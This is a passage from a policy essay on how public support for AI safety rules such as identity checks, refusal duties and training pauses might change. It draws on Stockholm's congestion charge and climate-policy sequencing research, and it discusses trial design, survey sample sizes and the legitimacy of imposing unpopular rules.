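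Mistaken or unexplained lockouts would threaten support more than the few minutes a check takes. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If a law extended checks from risky capabilities to all chatbot use, the forecast should change to a fall in support, because far more people would face the checks and support for age checks on AI services starts at only a little over half.

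The main developers already train their chatbots to refuse many dangerous requests, so a legal duty to refuse them would mostly write existing practice into law, and users would have little to get used to. Support would depend on how people reacted to mistaken refusals. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose would notice being refused, but nobody would see the poisonings that refusals prevented. Many users could rephrase the question or try another model, which would limit both their anger and the rule's effect. Confidence in this prediction would be low if the law punished companies for every dangerous answer, because they would then have a strong reason to refuse too much.

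A pause on larger training runs, the long computations that produce new models, most resembles a congestion charge before its launch. The pause would start amid a public fight, and many people would expect it to do serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. People who worry about a problem also may not support a particular remedy. Eliasson cites surveys in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in which 65% to 80% of people saw congestion as one of the most important urban problems, yet those who worried about it were no more likely to support a charge.

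Support for a pause could still rise above its level just before the pause began. Existing chatbots would keep working, so the first months might seem much less harmful than opponents had predicted. Opponents could also find it harder to present a pause as an attack on the industry, because some leaders of AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Support is almost as likely to fall, especially if a Chinese developer releases a clearly better model during the pause.

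## Choosing the order and timing of measures

An early rule can make later ones easier or harder to introduce. Sequencing means choosing an order that makes the later rules easier to introduce. Most of the theory comes from research on climate policy, where governments have struggled to introduce carbon prices. Like congestion charges, carbon prices put a visible cost on voters.

### How early measures can make stricter ones possible

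In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) describe four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the worry that other countries will not act. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers enough for a stricter policy to follow. They illustrate the theory with Germany and California, but acknowledge that it is hard to prove one policy led to the next.

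Costs can fall as an industry gains practice. In 2000, solar power in Germany needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. Guaranteed prices created a protected market in which developers could learn. Solar became far cheaper, though the global market eventually drove much of the fall. Germany raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050.

Congestion charging also became cheaper to introduce. Stockholm's system cost about €200 million, partly because its planners feared the political consequences of a breakdown and paid for spare equipment and staff. Extending the system to Gothenburg cost €76 million, about half of which went on a new national computer system, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson. But support was always lower in Gothenburg, which suggests that a second city can adopt the same technology without gaining the same public acceptance.

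For AI, testing costs are the most likely to fall. The first outside reviewers have to work out what to test and how, but later ones can reuse some of that work, so a rule requiring review before release would cause shorter delays if it were introduced later. The saving is less certain than it was for solar panels, because a new model may have abilities that the old tests do not cover.

Early policies can also create supporters. California's renewable energy companies and electricity utilities opposed a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules, and it failed. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* reports that, of 54 governments that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013, nearly two-thirds had first introduced a policy that helped renewable energy companies. This does not show that the first policy led to the second, because governments that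 care about the climate may adopt both. The count also leaves out governments that helped renewable companies but did not go on to adopt carbon pricing.

Auditors and testing companies could play this part for AI, since stricter rules would bring them more work. But the companies they inspect would usually pay them, so they might prefer frequent audits to demanding ones. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner warn in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that the groups a policy favours may extract too much from it, and that a poor policy may become hard to replace.

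Swedish politicians came to support congestion charges as part of deals to build railways and roads. Planners estimated that Gothenburg's new rail link would return only €0.45 of benefit for each euro spent, and Stockholm's metro extensions only €0.30. Börjesson and Kristoffersson point out that such deals are hard to change when new facts emerge, because so many parties negotiated them.

Institutions take time to build. When California's Air Resources Board took on climate policy, it had regulated air quality for decades and already had expert staff and a working relationship with the legislature. Incident reporting could give AI regulators a similar start. California now receives reports of critical incidents from developers, and an office that has studied them for two years should be better at deciding which tests to require, provided the state hires people who can understand the reports.

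The fourth barrier, inaction elsewhere, falls as other governments copy a rule. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, so a developer that already complies in one state has less to gain by fighting the other. But copying between American states does little to address the objection about China.

None of these mechanisms requires the public to change its mind. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) note that earlier research had mostly studied interest groups, so they studied voters in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*. Just before a Swiss referendum on a climate law in June 2021, they asked people to rate packages of climate policies from 1 to 5.

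Among people who said earlier policies rewarding climate-friendly behaviour had not influenced them, the average rating fell from 3.04 with no petrol tax to 2.66 with a tax of 0.56 francs a litre. Among those who reported some influence, it fell only from 3.16 to 3.09. Montfort and colleagues describe this as a correlation, since people who already like climate policy may be more willing to say it influenced them. But the link was particularly strong among conservative voters, which makes that explanation less likely.

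They also compared places with different numbers of charging stations for electric cars. As the tax rose, the rating fell from 3.16 to 2.86 in places with no stations, but only from 2.94 to 2.89 in places with many. Both groups rated the highest tax almost the same, so having an alternative nearby was not associated with much more support for that tax.

If the idea carries over to AI, a government that wanted identity checks could first offer people a quick, private way to prove their age, and require it only after many had used it.

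### The Stockholm bypass

In 2006, Stockholm's planners exempted the Essinge bypass from the congestion charge to protect public acceptance. The bypass had some of the worst bottlenecks in the region, but decision-makers thought it essential to keep one free route between north and south. They worried that drivers avoiding the charge would crowd onto the bypass, but congestion there did not increase.

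In the 2013 poll, after seven years of experience with the original charge, 47% of city residents favoured charging on the bypass and 53% opposed it, excluding the undecided. The authorities introduced the bypass charge anyway in January 2016, with a peak price of €3. The media carried almost no criticism, although the original charge had made headlines almost daily.

The reception may have been quiet partly because all the established parties now supported congestion charges, so no major politician led the opposition. Drivers also knew how the cameras and bills worked, and the revenue would help pay for the metro. A large visible benefit is a less likely reason, because peak traffic on the bypass fell by only about 5%. Börjesson and Kristoffersson give no later poll on the bypass, so people may have been resigned to the charge rather than in favor of it.

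An AI safety rule could start with a similar gap, for example by requiring identity checks for a few risky capabilities but not for ordinary chatbot use. If the legislature later extended the checks, it should expect much less support for the extension than for the existing rule, but it might face much less opposition than if it had tried to introduce all the checks at once.

The drawback is that Stockholm left some of its worst bottlenecks uncharged for ten years. With an AI rule, a delay that long could be dangerous if the exemption covered the uses that could do the most serious harm. Legislators should therefore choose exemptions that make the rule less of a nuisance without removing much of its protection.

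### When a mild measure displaces a strong one

A mild first step can also weaken support for a stronger one, because people may feel that the government has dealt with the problem. The thermostatic model predicts this kind of fall in demand.

In one series of experiments, Americans decided whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could choose only the tax, while others could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was 70% when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was available, even though people could choose both. A larger repeat found a smaller, borderline statistically significant drop, from 72% to 63%. Offering a nudge about retirement savings did not change support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once.

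The participants seem to have overestimated what the nudge could do. In a later experiment, 60% of those who considered the nudge first supported the tax, compared with 72% of those who also learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Being honest about the limits of a mild measure may therefore protect support for a stronger one without making the mild one less popular.

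Voluntary action by companies can also make people less likely to seek strict regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes had this effect on voters, environmental activists and government officials, especially when every company in an industry had joined.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes close to meeting that condition. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The six include most of the leading American developers. Their joint promise could reduce pressure for a binding rule more than a promise by one company would.

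Reassuring the public could also weaken demand for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) concludes that people with high trust in AI may be less supportive of government intervention. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology companies made no significant difference. An accord that made AI seem safer could therefore reduce support for regulation even among people who did not trust the companies. Both results are correlations, so neither shows how much a particular announcement would change opinion.

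Raimi (2022) recommends describing an early measure accurately and presenting it as a step towards a larger goal. A government could say, for example, that a disclosure law will show what companies test but will not stop them from releasing a dangerous model. Announcing the later steps could, however, make people less supportive. In a large survey experiment in Germany, information about more ambitious climate policies reduced support, particularly when it emphasised rising carbon prices.

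All these experiments measured immediate reactions, so the displacement might fade. Stockholm and California both introduced stricter measures after milder ones, which shows that displacement is not inevitable. But the risk matters most for rules that are already popular, such as safety testing before release. A weaker first version of such a rule could win over few more people and might make a strong version seem unnecessary. A shortage of qualified testers or unfinished standards are better reasons to start small.

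The case for starting small is stronger for user-facing rules. Only a little over half of people support age checks on AI services, so a limited first version could show whether the checks work before most people have to use them.

### How long to wait and where elections should fall

Research offers little guidance on timing. *Increasing public support for climate policy* lists timing, sequencing and trials among the subjects that need more study. The pre-launch dip in support is a reason to start a rule soon after deciding on it, because opponents can campaign in the meantime, before anyone has experienced the rule.

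New York shows how an election can lengthen that period. Governor Hochul appeared at a rally for the congestion charge in December 2023, as Trotter recounts. The $15 charge was due to start on June 30, 2024, about four months before the November elections. A Siena poll in April, reported by Grist, found 25% of the state's voters in favour and 63% against.

Hochul paused the charge that June. She cited the slow economic recovery and the burden on poorer residents, but Grist's sources said she also feared upsetting voters in swing districts. The pause left a $15 billion gap in the city's plans for public transport. Days after the election she revived the charge at $9, and it began in January 2025.

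By December 2024, before anyone had paid, support in Siena's poll had risen to 29% and opposition had fallen to 51%, 12 points lower than in April. The lower price and the end of the election campaign may both have helped, but two polls are not enough to separate these causes. Using the April poll as the "before" figure would wrongly credit this fall to experience.

Under the original plan, the charge would have been running for about four months when people voted in November 2024. It instead started in January 2025, 22 months before the next election for governor. That is much better timing for a politician who wants voters to judge a working scheme. Stockholm's charge had majority support within four months, but New York's did not have it statewide after five, so relying on four months would have been risky. A year between the start and the next election is a safer minimum, and it is easiest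 to get by starting soon after an election.

Postponing a launch until after an election is riskier than planning for that date from the start. While New York's congestion charge was on hold, most voters wanted the governor to stop it permanently. A different decision by the governor or a court could have ended it before anyone had tried it. The charge also started at a lower price, which raises less revenue from each driver and gives drivers less reason to leave the car at home.

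A longer wait does not always reduce support. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began about a year after parliament passed it, and support remained high throughout. Waiting is riskier when a rule has organised opponents and many people expect to lose from it. But starting before the system works would be worse than waiting, because failed checks or wrongly closed accounts would give people a bad first experience.

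A gap of six months to a year between deciding on an identity check and starting it seems reasonable, although no experiment has tested that range. Rules for companies can have a longer gap with less risk to public support, because few people follow their progress.

### The order AI rules are following

The European Union is introducing its AI Act in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* begins with bans on certain uses of AI in February 2025, followed by duties for developers of general-purpose models that August. The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. Its powers to investigate developers, order changes and impose fines began on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Rules meant to help people recognise AI systems and synthetic content started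 the same day.

In July 2026, the EU amended the timetable through the Digital Omnibus law. The law gave AI providers more time, until December 2, 2026, to start marking generated content, according to the law firm VdA. On the same date, new bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

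The longest postponement affects "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The delay was partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

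The American timetable has the opposite problem. Reuters reported that companies in the White House Accord must hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Auditors may therefore spend at least a month without a common standard to check the companies against. The accord is also voluntary, so it does not count as an AI safety rule.

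| Measure | Timetable | What the public can notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Very little, unless the Commission fines a company or delays a product |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Very little, apart from news of an incident |
| EU transparency rules | August 2026; marking by providers from December 2026 | Notices and labels on AI systems and content |
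| EU bans on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | December 2026 | Missing apps or refused requests; fewer such images, if enforcement works |
| White House Accord | Auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Very little |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers register by January 1, 2027 | Very little |
| New York's chatbot act | January 1, 2027 | Age checks for some features |
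| EU rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Possibly changes to hiring, education and essential services |

This order broadly fits sequencing theory, because rules that build expertise and reporting systems come before many of the rules that affect users. Pahle and colleagues allow for sequences that come about by accident, so the theory can apply even though several governments are acting separately.

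The order does much less to familiarize the public with AI safety rules. SB 53 could be in force for years without giving Californians anything to get used to. For many people, the first noticeable AI rule will be a label in Europe or an age check in New York. If people judge unfamiliar rules by familiar ones, as Eliasson argues they do with congestion charges, a clumsy age check could damage support for later rules unrelated to age. Labels are less burdensome, but people may learn to ignore them, as many have with cookie notices.

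Hochul signed New York's chatbot act in October 2026, less than three months before it takes effect. The short wait gives opponents less time to campaign against it, but increases the risk that companies will introduce poorly tested checks. Pollsters who want a baseline have until the end of December to ask New Yorkers about the exact burden they will face.

Europeans have no experience of the postponed high-risk rules, so a survey in 2027 could measure what they think of the plan, but not whether experience has changed their minds. The same would be true of New York's age checks if Congress overrode the state law before January. Governments are more likely to delay or cancel rules that meet strong opposition, so studies of AI rules may have the same selection problem as studies of congestion charges.

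## Designing a trial of an AI safety rule

A trial lets people experience a rule before anyone decides whether to keep it. Stockholm introduced its congestion charge this way, and a government could do the same with an AI safety rule. Such a trial would measure the rule's burden well but would show very little about whether it prevents disasters.

### How Stockholm ran its trial

In June 2003 Stockholm's city council decided to ask the Swedish government for permission to hold a trial, according to the City of Stockholm's *Facts and results from the Stockholm trial* (2006). Parliament passed the necessary law a year later. The national road agency was responsible for the technology and the city for the evaluation.

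The Green party had wanted a several-year trial. Legal complaints about the purchase of the technology delayed the start, as Eliasson (2007) explains in *The Stockholm congestion charging system*, and the charge ran for only seven months, from January 3 to July 31, 2006. The trial was still full-scale, because drivers had to pay real money to pass any of the 18 control points around the inner city.

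Public transport expanded first, in August 2005, with 197 new buses, 16 new bus lines and about 25% more park-and-ride capacity. The extra services continued for five months after the charge stopped, according to *Stockholm Congestion Tax Trial* (2007), a page from EMTA, an association of European transport authorities. The national government paid for everything, from a budget of 3.8 billion kronor (about €420 million).

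The main goal of Stockholm's congestion charge, set in advance, was to cut the number of vehicles crossing the boundary by 10% to 15%, and the actual reduction was about 22%. But politicians wanted faster traffic, and Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, calls it somewhat illogical to express that aim as a number of vehicles. The number was easy to measure but gave little information about speeds, so the designers worked mainly from congestion at the worst bottlenecks. The designers of an AI trial could make a similar mistake by counting completed identity checks, which would not show whether the checks had stopped anyone dangerous.

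The evaluation produced almost 30 reports, on subjects ranging from air quality to taxis. A panel of experts from universities, consultancies and a research institute summarised them. Eliasson, who chaired the panel, had also led the early design of the charge. An AI trial should give those two jobs to different people, since a designer has a reason to hope for good results.

The delay damaged part of the evaluation. Researchers had collected travel diaries in autumn 2004, expecting to repeat the survey a year later with the charge in force. They had to repeat it in spring 2006 instead. People travel differently in spring than in autumn, and many respondents had moved or changed jobs since the first survey. It was too late by that spring to collect a spring baseline, as Nyström (2014) notes in *The Stockholm Trial report*. If the start of an AI trial slips by more than a few months, researchers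 should repeat the baseline survey.

Switching off the charge before the September vote tested its effect a second time. Traffic immediately rose almost to its old level, which is strong evidence that the charge had caused the fall. Eliasson attributed the small remaining difference mainly to roadworks on two bridges, but Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, put it at 5% to 10% and thought some drivers had kept their new habits.

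### Which features of the trial mattered

The timing of the vote probably mattered most. Opponents had proposed a referendum because they were confident of winning it. Eliasson considers the decision to hold it after the trial crucial. A vote just before the launch would have come when support was lowest.

Eliasson also reports that he and three other leading figures in the trial often attributed its success to working technology, drivers who knew what to do, a visible fall in congestion, solid figures from researchers, and clear goals. These insiders were explaining the success after the event and may have given too much credit to the things they controlled. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, also call the visible gains in travel time pivotal to the change in attitudes, but Eliasson's later analysis of the opinion surveys found that beliefs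 about congestion explained only a small part of that change.

The evidence that the technology worked is better. Planners expected customer services to receive 30,000 calls a day, but it received an average of 2,200 a day in May 2006. Of about 115,000 daily tax decisions, the tax agency investigated 100 and drivers appealed against five. This reliability was expensive, because a seven-month trial left no time to recover from a bad start. *So you're considering introducing congestion charging?* (Eliasson, 2010) argues that a system that failed at the start would almost certainly not have survived.

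The trial also exposed problems that the authorities could fix. Businesses struggled because they received a separate bill for each day and, at first, had only five days to pay it. The authorities later switched to monthly bills, which did not affect traffic. Eliasson advises governments to secure the legal power to make minor adjustments while a charge is running. That power would be just as useful in an AI trial, as long as the regulator recorded the date of each change so that researchers could account for it.

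The new buses started months before the charge, so the evaluators could study their effect on traffic separately. They concluded that the buses accounted for at most 0.1% of the reduction in traffic. Nyström still describes better public transport as one of the biggest reasons for the trial's success. Better transport may have made the charge seem fairer or less frightening even to people who never took a new bus, but no study measured that effect.

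### Trial runs in the laboratory

Researchers could not observe how Stockholm would have voted without a trial, but a laboratory experiment can examine trial runs under controlled conditions. In *The impact of trial runs on the acceptability of environmental taxes* (Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, 2014), participants traded in a market where purchases harmed other people, and voted on whether to introduce a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause to others. The experiment used two versions of the tax. In theory they were equivalent, and either would have left participants with more money.

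Many participants still opposed both taxes, and opposition to one was considerably stronger than to the other. A trial run could overcome the initial aversion to either.

A trial can help voters see a benefit of a rule that they missed beforehand, as in this made-up example. Suppose five people can each buy a product that earns the buyer 10 tokens but costs each of the other four people 4 tokens. If everyone buys it, each person gains 10 tokens and loses 16, a net loss of 6. A tax of 16 tokens per purchase stops the purchases, so nobody gains or loses anything. A voter may at first see only that the tax takes away her profit of 10 tokens, but after the trial she can see that it leaves her 6 tokens better off.

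Janusch, Kroll and colleagues found a similar pattern in their laboratory experiment, where support for a congestion charge was highest after participants had experienced it. In both experiments, though, participants could see the benefit in their own earnings within the session. If an AI safety rule delayed a user by five minutes and helped prevent a rare disaster, she would notice only the delay. The laboratory results therefore support trials of rules whose burden people overestimate more than trials of rules whose benefit they cannot see.

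### Setting the terms of an AI trial

Identity checks for risky capabilities, such as advanced help with biology or hacking, are a good candidate for a trial. Users would notice them, nobody knows how much of a nuisance they would be, and a government could easily remove them. A duty to publish safety tests is a poor candidate, because most people would not notice it.

A temporary pause on larger training runs would be a misleading test of a permanent one, because a company that expected the pause to end could prepare its data and computers and start training on the first day allowed. Stockholm's planners similarly worried that drivers would wait for a short trial of the congestion charge to end without changing their habits. Traffic fell on the first day, but drivers had an immediate financial reason to change their routes, and a company would lose much less by waiting for a pause to end.

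The trial should cover every service that offers the risky capability, including small and foreign ones where the law can reach them. It also needs a separate sample of people who go through a check. Stockholm's congestion charge affected many people, but the burden fell unevenly. Over two weeks, 43% of private cars in the county incurred the charge at least once, but only about 2% of car owners paid as much as they would have for a return trip every weekday at the average price. An identity check for a few capabilities would affect far fewer people, and a general opinion poll could miss them almost entirely.

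A year is a sensible length for a trial because it would give opinion time to settle and would probably include the release of several new models. In Stockholm, traffic across the boundary was down 28% in January and 23% in February before settling at 20% to 22% below the previous year's level, so the first two months exaggerated the effect. In the UK, support for age checks fell within a week and had partly recovered eight months later.

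The evaluators should also write down in advance what would count as failure. The limits in this table are only examples, and a regulator would need to set its own.

| What to measure | Source | Example of failure | How well a year-long trial can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a check | Company records and independent test users | Half of checks take over five minutes | Very well |
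| Legitimate users locked out | Appeals and a random sample of refusals | More than 1 in 200 | Well |
| Movement to services without checks | Usage of both kinds of service | More than 10% of affected users | Fairly well |
| Support for the rule | Surveys in the trial region and a comparison region | Falls 10 points relative to the comparison region | Fairly well |
| Dangerous users who get past the check | Testers who pose as malicious users | No fewer than before the trial | Fairly well, for known methods |
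| Disasters prevented | Incident reports | No useful limit | Hardly at all |

Records are better than people's own accounts for most of these measures, since Stockholm's drivers did not notice most of the change in their own trips.

Even a well-measured trial can end in an argument about which costs count. Eliasson calculated that Stockholm's charge produced a net benefit of about 650 million kronor a year, whereas an economic evaluation called *The Stockholm Toll* found that costs exceeded benefits by more than a billion. Much of the gap comes from public transport costs. *The Stockholm Toll* counted 580 million kronor a year for extra services and over 200 million for worse service quality, while Eliasson counted 64 million for extra capacity and 15 million for crowding. More traffic data would not have settled whether the charge made all those extra services necessary. For an AI trial,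 both sides should agree beforehand whether to count, for example, the cost of identity systems that companies had already planned to build.

The law must also specify what happens when the trial ends. If the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it, opponents have a real chance to win, as they had in Stockholm. But a lapse would let a dangerous user wait for the checks to stop. One solution is to suspend most of the checks before the legislature decides but keep those for the most dangerous capabilities.

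A trial makes a permanent rule more likely for financial reasons too. The national government could not recover the money it had spent on Stockholm's charging system, so Eliasson argued that the decision to continue should ignore that cost. An expensive identity system would have the same effect. Opponents would have some reason to treat its trial as a first step towards a permanent rule, which is partly why it matters whether a government may impose a trial against the wishes of a majority.

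### How many people to survey and how long to wait

Opinion is fairly cheap to measure. Suppose support for identity checks rises from 40% before the trial to 50% at the end. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that rise, known as 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of people they need in each of two independent surveys is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

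Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. Substituting the figures gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

A total of 770 interviews would be enough to detect a ten-point rise. Smaller changes need much larger surveys. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 people in each survey. Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number needed, because most of them will not have changed their minds. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6, about 155 people would be enough to detect the ten-point rise, though researchers would need to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

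These figures apply to simple random samples of the group being studied. If only one person in ten had gone through an identity check, a general survey would need 3,850 respondents to include 385 who had. Asking the services to invite a random sample of their users would be much cheaper.

Prevention is far harder to measure. Suppose a certain kind of serious AI harm occurs once in five years on average, at random times. The expected number in a six-month trial is then 0.1, and the probability of seeing none is:

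e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Even without the rule, there would be a 90% chance of six months with no disaster. If the rule prevented half of disasters, that chance would rise to 95%, so an observer who saw no disaster could hardly tell whether the rule was useful.

A longer trial would not solve this. Without the rule, the chance of seeing no harm is still 82% over a year, and it takes about 15 years to fall to 5%. The trial would have to last that long for an absence of harm to be surprising enough to count as good evidence that the rule works, and the models would have changed greatly by then.

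Stockholm's seven-month trial of a congestion charge was too short to draw conclusions from reported road accidents, even though these are much more common than AI disasters. The evaluators instead used known relationships between traffic, speed and injuries to estimate that the charge would reduce injuries inside the boundary by 5% to 10%.

AI researchers could also measure an intermediate step, such as how often testers with false identities obtain dangerous help. Road engineers have decades of accident data connecting speed with injuries, but nobody has comparable data connecting a successful test with a real attack. The result could therefore show that a check is harder to evade, but not how many attacks it prevents.

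### Sunset clauses, regional trials and sandboxes

Governments can also make a rule temporary with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision but does not by itself provide a baseline, an evaluation or a comparison. The US Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, ten years after it began, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that had been due to expire.

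Sunset clauses suit company-facing rules that could soon become outdated, such as a testing standard written for today's models. But they also let a small group end a popular rule just by delaying its renewal.

A regional trial introduces a rule in one place and uses a similar place as a comparison. New York's law requiring age checks for chatbots is permanent, but from January 2027 it could provide much of the same evidence if researchers surveyed people there and in a similar state without such checks. This approach works best for rules that users encounter directly. If one state required safety testing before release, a company would probably sell the same tested model everywhere, so people in the comparison state would benefit too.

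Random assignment would give an even better comparison. A regulator could have a service introduce identity checks for a randomly chosen half of its users, then for everyone else six months later. Any large difference between the two groups in cancellations or complaints would almost certainly be due to the checks. But users might object to the unequal treatment, and dangerous users could look for an account in the unchecked half.

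In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator lets selected companies try a product under supervision and usually relaxes some of the rules that would normally apply. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. A sandbox can show whether a product is safe with fewer rules, but not whether the public would accept more, because ordinary users do not experience a new burden.

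Utah's trial of AI prescribing shows how to loosen oversight in stages. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

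These stages can catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such errors among the first 500 patients. A trial of identity checks could still use the same approach, with staff reviewing every refusal at first, then a random sample once wrongful refusals had become rare.

### How a trial can go wrong

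A major AI incident during the trial could change opinion for reasons unrelated to the rule. A smaller unrelated event complicated the evaluation of Stockholm's congestion charge. A boat had damaged a bridge on the Essinge bypass, and the bridge returned to full capacity just as the charge began. Traffic rose overnight on the bypass and in a connecting road tunnel, and nobody could say for certain how much of the increase in the tunnel was due to the charge.

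This problem would show up in an AI trial as a sudden change in support in both the trial and comparison regions. Suppose that after an attack involving a chatbot, support for identity checks rises by 12 points in the trial region and eight in the comparison region. The best estimate of the trial's effect is the difference, four points. Stockholm's evaluators made a similar comparison for shops and found that sales of durable goods in the city's shopping centres had changed at the same rate as in the rest of the country.

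This method assumes that the incident would have affected both regions equally. Researchers can make that assumption more credible by surveying both regions several times before the trial and checking that opinion moves in parallel. Using a comparison region also requires larger samples. Detecting a ten-point effect takes about 760 people in each of four surveys, instead of 385 in each of two without a comparison region. If the incident happens in only one of the regions, the comparison fails, and the best remedy is to extend the trial or add other comparison regions.

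Changing a question's wording can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. In August 2009 a Stockholm poll asked whether the congestion charge should go up, go down or stay the same. Börjesson and colleagues added the 18% who wanted an increase to the 56% who wanted no change, and interpreted the total as 74% support. But respondents couldn't choose abolition, and a poll using the usual referendum question a year later found only 67% support, excluding "don't know" answers. Researchers should publish the exact wording before the trial begins and keep it. If they have to change it, they should ask the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half, then measure the difference.

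Companies may behave better while regulators are watching, for example by assigning their best staff to appeals during the trial and cutting the team afterwards. The warning signs are a sudden improvement just before the trial and a decline once it ends. To detect these, independent testers should use ordinary accounts, without warning the company, and keep testing after the decision on the rule. They would also catch a company that needlessly slowed its checks in order to turn users against the rule.

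Some users will move to services that the rule does not cover, so checks could appear to work because the most determined users had left. Use of the covered services would then fall while use of foreign services or models run on people's own computers rose. A comparison region helps separate this movement from general growth in those alternatives. The remedy is to extend the rule to the main alternatives where possible, and otherwise to count the loss of these users as a drawback of the rule.

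A short trial may miss slower ways of avoiding a rule. Stockholm exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charge, and they made up 2% of crossings during the trial. By December 2008 their share had reached 14%, partly because the exemption encouraged people and companies to buy them. The authorities then ended the exemption for newly registered cars. Permanent identity checks for AI users would also need monitoring after the trial, since developers of models not covered by the rule would have time to attract users who disliked the checks.

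Finally, a trial can end before people get over their first irritation, while complaints and opposition are still falling. Researchers can detect this by surveying opinion after one month, three months, six months and a year, and by comparing new users with those who passed their check months ago. If opposition is still falling in the final survey, the legislature should extend the trial by a fixed period that the original law allows. Without that limit, supporters could keep extending an unpopular trial until they got the survey result they wanted.

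## Whether later approval makes an unpopular rule legitimate

A government isn't entitled to impose an unpopular rule just because it expects people to approve of it within a year or two. A rule is legitimate if everyone bound by it has reason to accept it, including those who disagree with it. A prediction that they will approve later doesn't give them that reason today, but a fair decision and a real chance to undo it might.

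The forecast may also be wrong, since a typical first-year rise would not give every congestion charge a majority.

Eliasson asks at the end of his Stockholm study whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce unpopular policies because voters will come to like them. He leaves the question open but worries that planners could take the fact that preferences change as permission to shape them.

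### How Stockholm got a trial and then a vote

During the 2002 election campaign, the Conservatives accused the Social Democrats of secretly planning road tolls in Stockholm. Annika Billström, who led the Social Democrats in the city, promised that there would be none in the next term. Her party won the city, county and national elections, but the small Green party held the balance of power in parliament and on the city council. In return for their support, the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge.

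*Expanding the Scope of Sustainability Planning* (Rader Olsson and Davis, 2017) uses documents and interviews with politicians and officials to reconstruct what followed. Billström's national colleagues more or less ordered her to hold the trial, and without it she could not have formed a majority on the council. Opponents could now object to how the decision had been made as well as to the charge, because Billström had broken a clear promise and two national parties had struck the deal, bypassing the city. According to Eliasson, opponents most often argued that the decision lacked democratic legitimacy. The Social Democrats replied that governing with other parties always requires compromise.

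Opponents then asked for a referendum. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed this, because it would let people vote against the charge and still vote for the party. The city's leaders agreed but insisted on holding it after the trial, together with the September 2006 election. Swedish referendums are advisory, but Billström promised to respect the result, even though polls then showed a majority against the charge.

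The terms of the vote still helped the charge. Its supporters had chosen the date, and only votes cast within the city counted, although many people who drove in from elsewhere also paid. Planners had put every charging point on city land, partly because they feared that neighbouring municipalities would use their control over land to block the trial. However, an earlier date would have favoured the opponents. City residents were also voting to tax themselves, since about half of the revenue came from people who lived inside the boundary.

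Voters approved the charge in the referendum, but the Social Democrats lost power in the election on the same day. The decision fell to four centre-right parties. The two largest in the city had opposed the charge, and one had wanted it. About a week before the parties took over the city, their national leaders announced in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the charge would become permanent, as part of a wider deal on transport investment. Eliasson thinks the referendum and this agreement gave the charge the democratic legitimacy it had lacked. Opponents had lost a vote they had asked for, and politicians from their own side honoured the result.

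### Gothenburg kept its charge after losing the vote

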